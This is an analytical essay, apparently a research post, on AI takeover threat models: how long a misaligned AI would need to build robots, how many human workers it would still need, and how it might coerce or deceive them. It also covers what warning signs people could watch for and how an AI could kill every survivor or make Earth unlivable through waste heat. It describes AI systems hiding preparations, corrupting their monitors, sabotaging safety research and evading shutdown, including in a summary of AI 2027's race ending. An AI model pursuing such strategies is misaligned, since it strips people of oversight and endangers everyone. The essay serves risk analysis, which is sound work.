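Suppose an AI kills everyone early and is left with robots and machines worth $10 million. A leading-edge chip factory costs roughly $20 billion. At Binder's growth rate of 0.59 a year, the AI's equipment would take 13 years to reach that value. Growth might be much slower, because the AI could not make everything it needed to grow until it had a chip factory and all of the factory's suppliers. Thirteen years is most or all of the time its batteries and inverters would last.

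The AI could salvage abandoned machines instead of building everything itself, which might save many years, but those machines would deteriorate. In Binder's data, industrial equipment loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value each year. At 15 per cent, it loses half its value in a little over four years. Some of that loss is obsolescence, which would not matter to the AI, but damage from rust and flooding would matter.

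Starting small might make faster growth possible. An engineer who commented on Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* had estimated how fast a machine shop could copy itself, though he called his estimate much cruder than Binder's. He thought a shop with human workers could double in about a year. If everything in it were five times smaller, most processes would run faster, and he estimated that with other improvements it could double in five weeks. The small shop could later make full-sized machines. At that rate, growing from $10 million to $20 billion would take only about a year. But the estimate is for a machine shop, and most of what an AI would have to replace is much harder to make than machine tools.

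## How many people an AI would still need, and whether they would cooperate

An AI that still depended on human labour might keep alive only the workers it needed. Most of humanity could then die years before machines could do every job, although extinction would not come until the AI no longer needed the last workers. How plausible this is depends largely on how many workers the AI would need.

In her debate with Lee, Cotra guessed that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of people, which Lee did not dispute. She asked whether thousands might be enough once millions of robots did most of the physical work. Those people would do the remaining odd jobs, much as workers in almost fully automated factories still pick things up and put them down. Lee thinks an AI would need far more people, because even if robots did 99 per cent of each task, someone would have to be at every mine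 and every broken cable to do the rest. He doesn't know whether that adds up to millions of people or hundreds of millions.

Lee's examples fit a whole modern economy better than an AI that looks after only itself. An AI could abandon most of the cables on telephone poles, because they run to homes and offices. It could also let most towns lose electricity and repair only the power lines to its own factories and data centres. But it could not move the mines, and the chip industry's suppliers are spread across several continents.

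### A rough headcount

Industry figures give a rough idea of how many people AI depends on today.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) counted 76 million energy workers in 2024, but its definition includes people who make cars and improve the energy efficiency of buildings. About 22.6 million of them work in electricity generation, grids and storage, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *IEA, Employment in the energy sector is growing twice as fast*.

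In *Data center staff shortages don't need to be a crisis*, Ascierto (2021) forecast that data centres worldwide would need nearly 2.3 million full-time staff in 2025. The forecast covers every kind of data centre, not only those that run AI. Uptime Institute's staffing estimates include contractors and assume that every site is fully staffed, which many are not (Uptime Institute, 2020).

The SEMI Foundation, the charitable arm of the chip industry's trade association, expects chipmaking to need 2.6 million workers by 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry faces critical talent crisis* reports that the industry will have to hire about a million more skilled workers by then, so the present number is lower. The United States has about 345,000 direct chip jobs, including design, according to Amtec's *The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (2026).

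No comparable figure exists for the chipmakers' suppliers, so the table uses an assumed figure equal to the number of people the chipmakers employ. The second column counts everyone in each industry, and the third counts only the share attributed to AI. The totals are simple arithmetic, not a published estimate.

| Part of the stack | Everyone in it | AI's share | How the share is worked out |
|---|---|---|---|
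| Electricity | 22.6 million | 0.2 million | AI's share of world electricity |
| Data centres | 2.3 million | 0.6 million | A quarter, assumed |
| Chipmaking | 2.6 million | 0.65 million | A quarter, assumed |
| Chipmakers' suppliers | 2.6 million, assumed | 0.65 million | A quarter, assumed |
| Total | About 30 million | About 2 million | |

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts of electricity. The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts on average, so AI would use a little under 1 per cent.

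The 30 million total fits Cotra's guess, but mostly because it includes nearly everyone who supplies electricity to homes and ordinary businesses. The 2 million total is probably too low, because an AI could not keep only a quarter of a chip factory or 1 per cent of a power line.

Both totals leave out miners, fuel suppliers, chemical workers, drivers, ships' crews and the people who build data centres. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts the workforce at OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene at over 5,000. But the electricity figure includes people who make and install new equipment, and an AI could do without many of them for a while if it only wanted to keep existing power stations running.

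The largest omission is the people who look after the workers. Suppose that each worker in the table needs two other workers to provide food, housing and medical care, and that half the population works. An AI that needed 30 million workers would then have to keep about 180 million people alive, and one that needed 2 million would have to keep about 12 million alive.

The IEA expects the energy industry to add 3.4 to 4.6 million jobs by 2035 under current policies, and says AI has so far done little to reduce the need for people who build, operate and maintain equipment. But AI is growing much faster than this workforce. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose 50 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, while energy employment grew 2.2 per cent in 2024. Each unit of AI therefore needs fewer people than it used to, even without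 better robots.

### Could the number fall to thousands?

If robots did 99 per cent of the work of 30 million people, 300,000 people would still have to do the rest. To cut that number to 3,000, robots would have to do 99.99 per cent of the work, the same hundredfold improvement that Waymo's software needed.

Distance makes it harder to reduce the number of people an AI would need, because a worker who spends only five minutes a day freeing a jammed machine still has to be near it. Globaïa has published an online map of the AI supply chain with 109 stages and 394 sites. It takes about four full-time workers to cover one post around the clock, so if each site always needs three people on duty, the 394 sites would need about 5,000 people. The map doesn't show every mine, power station or repair depot, so the real number would be higher.

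An industry organised as it is now therefore seems to need at least thousands of people. An AI could reduce the number further by stockpiling parts, closing sites it didn't need, or flying a few repair crews from place to place and accepting delays. Lee points out that if an AI needed only a thousand human-like bodies, it could use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. So an AI that needed only a few thousand people might not need them for long.

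### Why the number matters

An AI that needs tens of millions of workers needs a functioning society, because the workers have families and expect shops, schools and hospitals. If the AI killed most of the population, many of the survivors would stop work, flee or fight, and the power would fail. The AI would be much safer if it left the economy running and kept paying wages.

If the AI needed only thousands of workers, it could house them at a few guarded sites and feed them from stores. Cotra thinks a takeover could then depend on a handful of people whom the AI had coerced or who had chosen to side with it. The AI could look for people who would help for money, safety or ideological reasons, and it would not have to persuade anyone else. AI Impacts argues that winning over every skilled worker in the supply chain would be much harder than winning over a smaller group chosen for the purpose.

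Force can keep complicated industries going for years. In 1944, Nazi Germany used the labor of more than seven million foreign workers and prisoners of war, most of them under compulsion. In the Soviet Union, Andrei Tupolev designed a successful bomber while he was a prisoner. But prisoners in Germany sabotaged weapons, and both governments had many willing citizens to guard and supervise the forced workers. An AI would need loyal guards or armed machines, although it could watch every worker continuously, which no human government could do.

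An AI would not need to threaten most workers, and persuading workers around the world would be difficult only if they knew what they were agreeing to. The technicians who now run data centres work for wages, and few of them ask what each server is doing. If an AI gained control of their employer, they could keep working for the AI without knowing it.

### Workers with cameras and earpieces

Until robots are good enough to do physical work, people might do it with an AI supplying the knowledge. Cotra imagines unskilled workers wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces through which an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, but he hopes people would not put up with it.

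Instructing workers through earpieces would not greatly reduce the number of people an AI needed, since each job would still require someone to do the physical work. But it would let people without training do those jobs. When only a few thousand engineers know how to fix a certain machine, they can halt a factory by refusing to work. They would lose that power if the AI could talk anyone through the repair, because it could then replace them from a population of billions.

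However, the people who do many of these jobs would be hard to replace for now, because the work takes more than instructions. An AI could tell a beginner where to cut a high-voltage cable and how to join it, but the beginner would still need practice. According to the IEA, more than half of energy workers are in applied technical roles such as electrician, pipefitter and power-line worker, compared with a quarter of workers in the wider economy. More than half of the firms, unions and educators in an IEA survey reported critical hiring problems. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* notes that the US government's AI plan of July 2025 added skilled labour to chips, money and electricity as a limit on building AI infrastructure.

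### Would people notice the preparations?

AI Impacts argues that people could notice an AI making chips or maintaining its own power grid much more easily than they could tell whether it was deceiving them about its goals. People might also ask an AI to prove that it could rebuild itself, for example by designing self-copying space probes, but AI Impacts thinks this request would be obviously dangerous.

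This is convincing if the AI has to prepare in secret. A leading-edge chip factory needs a constant supply of power and materials. Epoch AI tracks data centres by satellite, and a factory with no known owner would attract attention. A site with a few thousand salvaged chips and its own solar panels would be much easier to hide, but it could not make new chips.

The AI may not need to hide anything, though, if companies automate their own production for profit, as Cotra expects, and governments do the same because they fear falling behind a rival. People would see the robots and automated factories but have no reason to treat them as a warning.

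This follows from how evidence works:

*odds of misalignment after seeing a sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if AI is misaligned ÷ chance of the sign if it is not)*

Suppose a company has a 90 per cent chance of automating its chip factory whether or not its AI is misaligned. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, so seeing the automated factory doesn't change the odds that the AI is misaligned. Now suppose a misaligned AI has a 10 per cent chance of secretly storing robots and an aligned one has a 0.1 per cent chance. Finding such a store multiplies the odds of misalignment by 100.

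The most informative warning signs would therefore be preparations that nobody had ordered, such as hidden stocks of chips, unexplained payments to technicians or changes that made a data centre harder to switch off. Cotra suggests watching for such signs, and expects that an AI model trying to take over in the near future would take steps towards self-sufficiency. But watching for them would not catch an AI that waited while people automated everything for their own reasons.

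### The race ending of AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* describes such a case in detail. In the "race" ending, one of two, a fictional American company called OpenBrain keeps using a system called Agent-4 after the company's safety researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned. The system then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals.

| Date in the scenario | What happens | Does the AI still need people? |
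|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | A committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | Yes, for almost all physical work |
| December 2027 | People have probably their last chance to stay in control | Yes |
| 2028 | The United States and China create special economic zones for robot factories | Yes, as builders and factory workers |
| End of 2028 | The zones produce a million robots a month | Yes, but less each month |
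| 2029 | The two countries' AIs strike a secret deal, and people realise they are obsolete | Only in a few niche industries |
| Mid-2030 | The AI kills everyone with biological weapons and drones | No |

In AI 2027, people build most of the robot economy. High salaries draw workers who have lost their jobs into the zones, where Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses, which display instructions over what the workers see. Investors provide trillions of dollars, and each government thinks it is arming against the other. According to a summary of the scenario, the AI can easily arrange wide deployment because AI 2027 assumes people wanted it anyway.

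The scenario also reverses AI Impacts's argument about detection. People detect the hidden motive when tests on Agent-4 suggest that it is sabotaging safety research. But the evidence is not conclusive and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, so the committee carries on. The factories are in plain sight, and hardly anyone tries to stop them.

The scenario's robot numbers are very optimistic. According to Epoch AI, output of humanoid robots has recently been doubling every six months. If that continued, factories would be making about 170,000 a month at the end of 2028, a sixth of the scenario's figure. But the scenario also includes other kinds of robots, and it assumes that a superintelligence designs the robots and converts existing factories to make them.

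If production started at a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and doubled yearly, factories would make about 32 million more by mid-2030. That would be more than the 30 million workers in the headcount, and robots can work around the clock, so the AI would have plenty of them when it attacked, if they were good enough. But the total would pass 20 million around the end of 2029, about two years after the build-up began. In Binder's calculation, reaching that number takes about four years, even with factories running day and night and no construction delays.

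*AI 2027* gives a doubling time of about a year for the zones if they did not trade with the rest of the economy. The scenario cites Forethought's work on the subject and largely agrees with it, so this figure is not independent support for the estimate in *The industrial explosion*.

When the scenario came out, its dates were already earlier than Kokotajlo's median forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, says Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on the scenario. They kept 2027 because he still thought it the single most likely year and changing it would have been annoying.

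Their later forecasts use a slightly different milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Several news articles about these changes made substantial errors, according to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

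In the scenario, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027. If that happened in mid-2028 instead and the later steps took just as long, the killing would move from mid-2030 to autumn 2031. But the revised milestone is about software, so it provides no new evidence that factories could make a million robots a month less than two years later.

### Control while the AI still needs people

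In the race ending, people lose control about two and a half years before they die. At the end of 2027 there are very few robots, so Agent-5 needs human workers for nearly everything physical. It decides against an open coup because people could probably still switch it off. Instead it becomes a trusted adviser to officials and military leaders, who almost always accept its recommendations. It has also corrupted the system that monitors it.

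An AI could keep this kind of control as long as the workers kept working and nobody who could shut it down wanted to. Human rulers have managed something similar. In British India, about a thousand senior officials governed some 300 million people. The government depended on Indian soldiers, clerks and railway workers, and it lasted nearly 90 years. Indians could have brought it down by refusing to work for it, but they took decades to organise resistance on that scale.

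To strike against an AI, workers would have to know that it was in control, agree to act, and organise over phones and networks that it could monitor. A strike could also hurt them, because a power cut that stopped the data centres might stop hospitals and water pumps too.

These workers' influence would depend on how quickly their absence disrupted the AI's operations. Most data centres have only batteries and a few days of diesel as backup, so the people who run the power supply could cause serious trouble almost immediately. A small crew could disconnect a single data centre without cutting off power to a city. Chip workers could do much less in the short term, because even at the loss rate in Meta's Llama 3 records, half the existing chips would still work after seven years, giving the AI a long time to find replacements.

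The AI could protect itself by running copies in many countries, so that no single group of workers could stop them all. The supply of new chips would be harder to protect. Globaïa lists 32 stages at which one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. People at one of those stages might be able to delay the AI's growth for years, but they could not quickly switch it off.

People's influence over an AI would shrink as robots took over their work. While the AI still needed tens of millions of people, they could use its dependence to demand that it submit to inspections or give up control of weapons. Once it needed only a few thousand, it could choose them and isolate them from anyone who might organise them.

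## How long it would take to kill everyone

An AI that no longer needed human workers would still need time to kill everyone. People could die in a deliberate attack, or because fast-growing industry made the Earth unlivable. An attack could kill most people much sooner than industrial growth would, but killing the last survivors might take longer than killing everyone else.

### RAND's test of three methods

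RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American. He and two colleagues began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

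Vermeer's team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, Vermeer expects that some people would survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. There aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports that the team also concluded that AI could not "at present" cause anyone to use nuclear weapons, because of the safeguards around them. That could change if governments gave AI a part in launch decisions.

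Other experts are less sure that humanity would survive a nuclear war. In October 2026, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* named nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as extinction threats this century, as Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reported. The commission considered both unlikely. Its main concern about nuclear war was famine, because particles in the upper atmosphere could block sunlight and ruin harvests, according to UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity*. The commission's 75-year horizon is the period in which such a catastrophe might happen, not how long it would take to kill everyone.

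RAND's second case was an engineered pandemic. The team could not rule out extinction by this route or determine whether it was likely. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. An AI would therefore have to take further action against communities that had isolated themselves.

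The third case was deliberate global warming. Vermeer thinks people could survive faster warming from carbon dioxide, if necessary by moving to the poles. But some greenhouse gases are much more powerful, and enough of them could leave nowhere habitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team called this "a true extinction threat" and a possible counterexample to their hypothesis, though they said it was unclear how AI would help bring it about. It would also be slow, because somebody would have to make the gases on an industrial scale without being caught, and the oceans would then take years or decades to warm.

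These are all known methods. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to them. This is a fair objection to treating RAND's study as proof of safety. However, one commenter replied that the critics should then describe another method, and without one there is no way to estimate how long extinction would take.

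### Why an attacker has to keep running

RAND's team concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all of the following:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't discover the plan
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

To kill everyone, an AI would need to operate without people, because it would still have survivors to kill after society collapsed. In the pandemic case, the team expected that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The AI could not then act against the survivors.

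This limits even an AI that doesn't care whether it survives. Such an AI has no need to rebuild the chip industry, but unless its first attack kills everyone, it still needs

*killing time < run-down time.*

If most data centres lost power within days or weeks, a suicidal AI that relied on them would probably leave many people alive. A small site with solar panels and salvaged chips might run for 10 to 20 years, which would be long enough to kill the survivors if the AI also had robots that could travel. Byrnes's scavenging AI started with only two robots. His simplified story also assumed that everyone died at the same moment, but if 800,000 people were still alive, some of them would be looking for the same solar panels as the AI.

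### Collapse and the last survivors

For an attacker, killing everyone is a very different task from ending civilisation, though public discussion often treats the two as the same. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. The people who survive a first attack are disproportionately those it could not easily reach, so repeating it may accomplish little.

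A pandemic can reach some places much later than others. COVID-19 had spread to every continent except Antarctica within about three months of the first known cases, but Tonga and Kiribati, which had closed their borders, had no community outbreak until early 2022. A more frightening disease would make more communities isolate themselves. Some people would also be at sea, at polar research stations or in shelters with stored food.

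Luisa Rodriguez studied whether the collapse of civilisation would lead fairly directly to extinction. She calls her work a first step, and she did not estimate how likely the original catastrophe was or whether survivors would ever recover modern technology. According to a summary of her interview in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she expects catastrophes to leave some regions largely unaffected, and her analysis suggests that as few as 300 survivors could restore the population. To leave fewer than 300, an attacker would have to kill all but about one person in 27 million.

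Having many separate groups makes extinction much less likely. If each group has the same chance of dying out, and what happens to one doesn't affect the others, then

*chance that every group dies out = (chance that one group dies out)^(number of groups)*

As an invented example, suppose there are 100 groups of people, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is about one in 38,000. If an AI hunted them and raised each group's chance of dying out to 99.9 per cent, the chance of extinction would be about 90 per cent. Research on collapse is therefore much more reassuring about disasters that end than about an enemy that keeps attacking. Even without an enemy, a ruined climate could threaten every group at once.

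If nothing pursued the survivors of an attack, extinction could take a lifetime. A group too small or scattered to sustain its population might still include a newborn who could live for another 80 years.

### Pursuit by robots

An AI with many robots could go after the survivors, as drones do in the race ending of *AI 2027*. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots already in use could be "a software update away" from serving hostile AI. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could also run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That would be hundreds of copies for each of 800,000 survivors, enough to track every one, though the AI might still have too few machines in the right places.

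Searching open ground could be quick. A million flying robots, each searching one square kilometre an hour, would cover all the world's land in about six days. They would have to repeat the search as people moved, and they would miss people in mines, dense forests and submarines. Those people would eventually have to come out for food, but the supplies in a well-stocked shelter can last a year or more. An AI with millions of good robots might therefore need between several months and several years to find everyone. This is a guess, since nobody has published a careful estimate.

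Existential Risk Observatory argues that the AI would not have to kill everyone quickly, because it would take over first. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of nine million that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. The example makes conquest look too easy, because German troops had already invaded and many soldiers had died in the fighting. But the general point is sound, because a conqueror only needs to break resistance, not kill everyone. An AI in secure control could then cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

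An AI that had taken over could also prepare by keeping records of where everyone lived, seizing the shelters and stationing robots near remote communities. The killing might then take days, after years in which people were alive but powerless.

### Extinction as a side effect

An AI might also kill everyone without intending to. In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that about 25 per cent of AI takeovers would cause human extinction within 300 years. He attributes 15 of those percentage points to industrial expansion. The AI would need land, materials and energy, and if it had no wish to keep people alive, its industry would eventually destroy the conditions they need to survive. He attributes about 4 points to AIs that want people dead and about 5 to killing during the takeover.

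In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that people would die passively while factories spread around them, because they would fight back. He therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. If he is right, industrial growth could kill people as a side effect only after an AI had subdued them almost instantly; otherwise they would die in a war.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The calculation below, which is simple arithmetic and not a published forecast, shows how soon this heat could matter.

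*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts the world's energy use at 633 exajoules a year. That is an average of about 20 terawatts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Ten doublings would multiply it by 1,024, to about 20,000 terawatts, or 40 watts per square metre. The added heat would be more than ten times the roughly 3 to 4 watts per square metre that greenhouse gases added by people now trap.

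A warmer planet radiates more heat into space, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature above absolute zero. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, so once it has warmed enough to get rid of the extra heat,

*new temperature = old temperature × (1 + added heat ÷ 240)^(1/4)*

Earth's average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin, or 15°C. The dates in this table use Binder's estimate of 4.3 years for the first doubling of energy production and 1.2 years for each later one.

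| Doublings | Energy use (terawatts) | Added heat (watts per square metre) | Warming | Years from full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 640 | 1.3 | 0.4°C | 9 |
| 8 | 5,100 | 10 | 3°C | 13 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 40 | 11°C | 15 |
| 12 | 82,000 | 160 | 40°C | 17 to 18 |

The real warming would probably be greater, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Climate scientists expect about 3°C of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which traps nearly 4 watts per square metre. At that ratio, the 40 watts per square metre from ten doublings of energy use would warm the Earth by about 30°C, although nobody has tested whether the ratio holds that far from present conditions. The oceans would not delay this for long, because their top 70 metres would warm by about 6°C in the first year if they absorbed all the heat.

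Warming of 11 degrees would make much of the tropics deadly in summer but might leave the polar regions habitable, while 40 degrees would leave almost nowhere habitable. Going from 11 to 40 degrees takes two more doublings, or less than two and a half years, so the estimate of 15 to 18 years doesn't depend much on how much heat people can survive. It depends much more on the growth rate, since ten doublings would take 31 years if each one after the first took three years.

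Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, find that an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if energy use grew by 1 per cent a year. Energy use would double about 14 times in that period. At Binder's rates, the same growth would take 20 years.

### Where the energy would come from

The waste-heat calculation assumes that the energy supply can keep doubling, which would be very difficult after ten doublings. The world would then be using about 650,000 exajoules a year. Nachtrieb and Smith's figures for all remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium add up to about 645,000 exajoules, enough for about a year. The AI would need fusion, which no power station yet uses, or reactors that get far more energy out of uranium.

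Solar power would add little heat, because the Earth already absorbs most of the sunlight that reaches it, but the panels take up space. At an average of 40 watts per square metre, generating 20,000 terawatts would require 500 million square kilometres of panels, about the area of the Earth's surface, including the oceans. An AI that ran on solar power therefore could not reach ten doublings on Earth with today's panels.

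The AI could still kill everyone by covering farmland with solar panels. The world has about 16 million square kilometres of cropland, and panels covering that area would supply 640 terawatts, which the AI would reach after five doublings. It would probably build on deserts first, since they are sunnier, but after a little more than eight doublings, in about year 13, panels would cover all the land on Earth. Farming would end between years 9 and 13 unless the AI chose to protect it, and grain stocks would then last a few months.

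Water could run short at about the same time. Industry now takes roughly 700 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year, out of a renewable supply of about 40,000 in the world's rivers and groundwater. If industrial water use doubled whenever energy use did, it would exceed the whole supply after six doublings, in about year 10. This may overstate the problem, because much of the water cools power stations and then returns to rivers, and an AI could recycle water or use seawater. Air pollution could kill many people even earlier, because an AI that didn't need to breathe would have no reason of its own to clean its exhaust gases.

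### What could prevent it

Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay a powerful AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and that the AI would lose less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people even slightly might therefore spare them, though it might still ruin the Earth and keep a few people in a shelter.

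He puts the chance that some small motive exists and is enough at about 70 per cent. It might not be enough if the AI were very impatient, or if several AIs were racing each other and none could risk slowing down. One of his readers put the chance of an AI caring even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post arguing that an indifferent AI would kill people, thought a takeover was reasonably likely to cause billions of deaths, but put the chance nearer to 50 per cent than 99. All these figures are guesses about the goals of systems that do not exist yet.

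The AI could also move its industry into space, where the waste heat would not warm the Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith argue that energy use cannot keep growing on Earth and would eventually have to draw on sunlight that misses the planet. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would profit from such a move, but the physics does not depend on his employer. The AI would first have to build a launch industry on Earth, and it might not have time. If it began only when the heat became a problem, it would have a few years before the next doublings made the planet unlivable.

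An AI might also stop growing to protect its own equipment, because chips and power stations are harder to cool in hot surroundings. But machines can work at temperatures that kill people, so an AI that stopped only for this reason might stop too late to prevent those deaths.

### Which wait is longer

These are rough estimates, and the last two count from full automation.

| Route | Time to the death of the last human |
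|---|---|
| Attack with no pursuit | Up to a lifetime, or never |
| Attack followed by pursuit with millions of robots | Several months to several years |
| Solar panels take all the farmland | About 9 to 13 years, plus months of stored food |
| Waste heat | About 15 to 20 years |

In a deliberate attack, building the machines an AI needs to sustain itself would take longer than killing everyone. Under Cotra's forecast, an AI might wait up to ten years to become self-sufficient before attacking, then need a few more years to find the last survivors. Under Lee's forecast, it would wait about 50 years before attacking, then need the same few years to find the survivors.

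Killing everyone with the heat from industrial growth would take longer than an attack, because industry would have to keep growing long after the AI had enough robots to survive without people. If full automation came within ten years, people would have about another decade before the heat became lethal, unless the AI drove them off the land sooner.

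## What build-out times change in estimates of near-term risk

If an AI has to become self-sufficient before it can safely kill everyone, then extinction by a given year can't be much more likely than self-sufficient AI by that year. More exactly,

*chance that AI causes extinction by a given year ≤ chance of self-sufficient AI by then + chance that AI kills everyone by then without being self-sufficient*

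The right-hand side is a ceiling. The real chance may be far lower, because self-sufficient AI might never harm anyone.

### Extinction before self-sufficiency

The second term covers an AI that doesn't care whether it survives, and one that overestimates its abilities, kills everyone and then runs out of electricity. It also covers people who use AI to kill. Axios lists such misuse as one of two broad paths to catastrophe that experts worry about, along with loss of control.

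Any of these attackers would have trouble killing the last survivors. An AI that relied on ordinary data centres would soon lose power. Human attackers could carry on without it, but to cause extinction they would have to find and kill everyone else and then die themselves.

Scavenging and new technology are harder to assign to a term. By Cotra's definition, an AI that could survive by either route is self-sufficient, so it belongs in the first term. In her debate with Lee, she described one new-technology route, from superintelligence to nanobots, as a separate branch of her forecast and said it was hard to argue that its probability was very low. Lee's forecast is mostly about robots, so anyone who uses his numbers but thinks he underrates scavenging or new technology would need to add them to the second term.

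Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the second term. The calculation below assumes 0.05 to 0.5 per cent a year, or 1 to 10 per cent over 20 years. The upper end is deliberately high to allow for concerns about scavenging and new technology.

### The ceiling in 2031, 2036 and 2046

Of these dates, Cotra gave a figure only for 2036 and Lee only for 2046, and Lee's 10 per cent is an upper limit. The other forecasts in this table are assumptions chosen to fit what they said. For example, Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI "might" exist within five years, which the table shows as a 25 per cent chance.

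| | 2031 | 2036 | 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient AI, Cotra | 25% (assumed) | 50% | 80% (assumed) |
| Self-sufficient AI, Lee | 1% (assumed) | 3% (assumed) | 10% |
| Extinction without self-sufficiency (assumed) | 0.25–2.5% | 0.5–5% | 1–10% |
| Ceiling with Cotra's forecast | 25–28% | 51–55% | 81–90% |
| Ceiling with Lee's forecast | 1–4% | 4–8% | 11–20% |

Under Lee's forecast, the ceiling is low enough to rule out some published estimates. The second term could account for 5 of the ceiling's 8 percentage points in 2036, so someone who agrees with Lee about robots should worry more about engineered diseases than about automated factories over the next ten years.

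Under Cotra's forecast, the ceiling on near-term risk rules out very little. The time needed to kill everyone lowers it slightly. If finding the last survivors took two years, an AI that waited until it was self-sufficient would have to reach that point by 2034 to kill everyone by 2036. Linear interpolation between Cotra's figures for 2031 and 2036 gives a 40 per cent chance of self-sufficiency by 2034.

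A third forecast falls between theirs. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives 2040 as the AI researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation. If that includes physical work, Erdil's ceiling would be below Cotra's in 2036 but above 50 per cent in 2046.

To turn a ceiling into an estimate, one also has to ask what self-sufficient AI would do. Suppose AI took over in half the cases where it became self-sufficient. Leaving out deaths from industrial expansion, which would probably take too long to matter by 2036, Greenblatt's guesses imply that about 10 per cent of takeovers would lead to extinction. Cotra's 50 per cent then becomes

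*50% × 50% × 10% = 2.5%*

Adding the second term gives 3 to 7.5 per cent. The inputs come from different people and are mostly guesses, so the result is only illustrative. But it shows that if Cotra is right about robots, the chance of extinction by 2036 depends mainly on what goals AI systems have and whether people keep control of the systems.

### Losing control years before extinction

People could lose the ability to prevent their extinction long before it happened. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi says people confuse the date when AI gains some ability with the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer affect the outcome. He says they also confuse these with the later dates of visible takeover and the death of every person.

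This timeline uses invented dates for the loss of control and assumes that killing everyone takes two years. The dates for self-sufficiency are Cotra's and Lee's medians.

| Event | Robots arrive as Cotra expects | Robots arrive as Lee expects |
|---|---|---|
| AI does nearly all AI research | 2028 | 2028 |
| People can no longer take back control | 2029 | 2029 |
| AI becomes self-sufficient | 2036 | 2076 |
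| The last human dies | 2038 | 2078 |

Slower robots delay extinction by 40 years here but don't delay the loss of control. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, extinction comes about two and a half years after the loss of control.

A low estimate of near-term extinction risk can be misleading because people could lose control years before extinction. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that people will permanently lose control by 2029, but is sure that AI can't become self-sufficient before 2036. She could put the chance of extinction by 2031 below 1 per cent, even though she thinks there is at least a 20 per cent chance that people will by then be unable to prevent it.

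Physical limits might also delay the loss of control. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that rogue AI would use military force to overthrow governments, and thinks seizing hard power is much more difficult than many people suggest. He quotes Cotra's account, in which a swarm of rogue AI agents first gains control of an AI company and its future systems, and could then seize power because governments and militaries had come to depend on those systems. If an AI needed its own robot army to do this, slow robot production would delay takeover as well as extinction. Slow production would matter much less if soldiers and officials carried out the AI's instructions.

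### Forecasts of AI abilities

The best-known timelines are about what AI will be able to do on a computer. The *AI 2027* group's earlier forecasts were mainly about when AI would automate coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) focused on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

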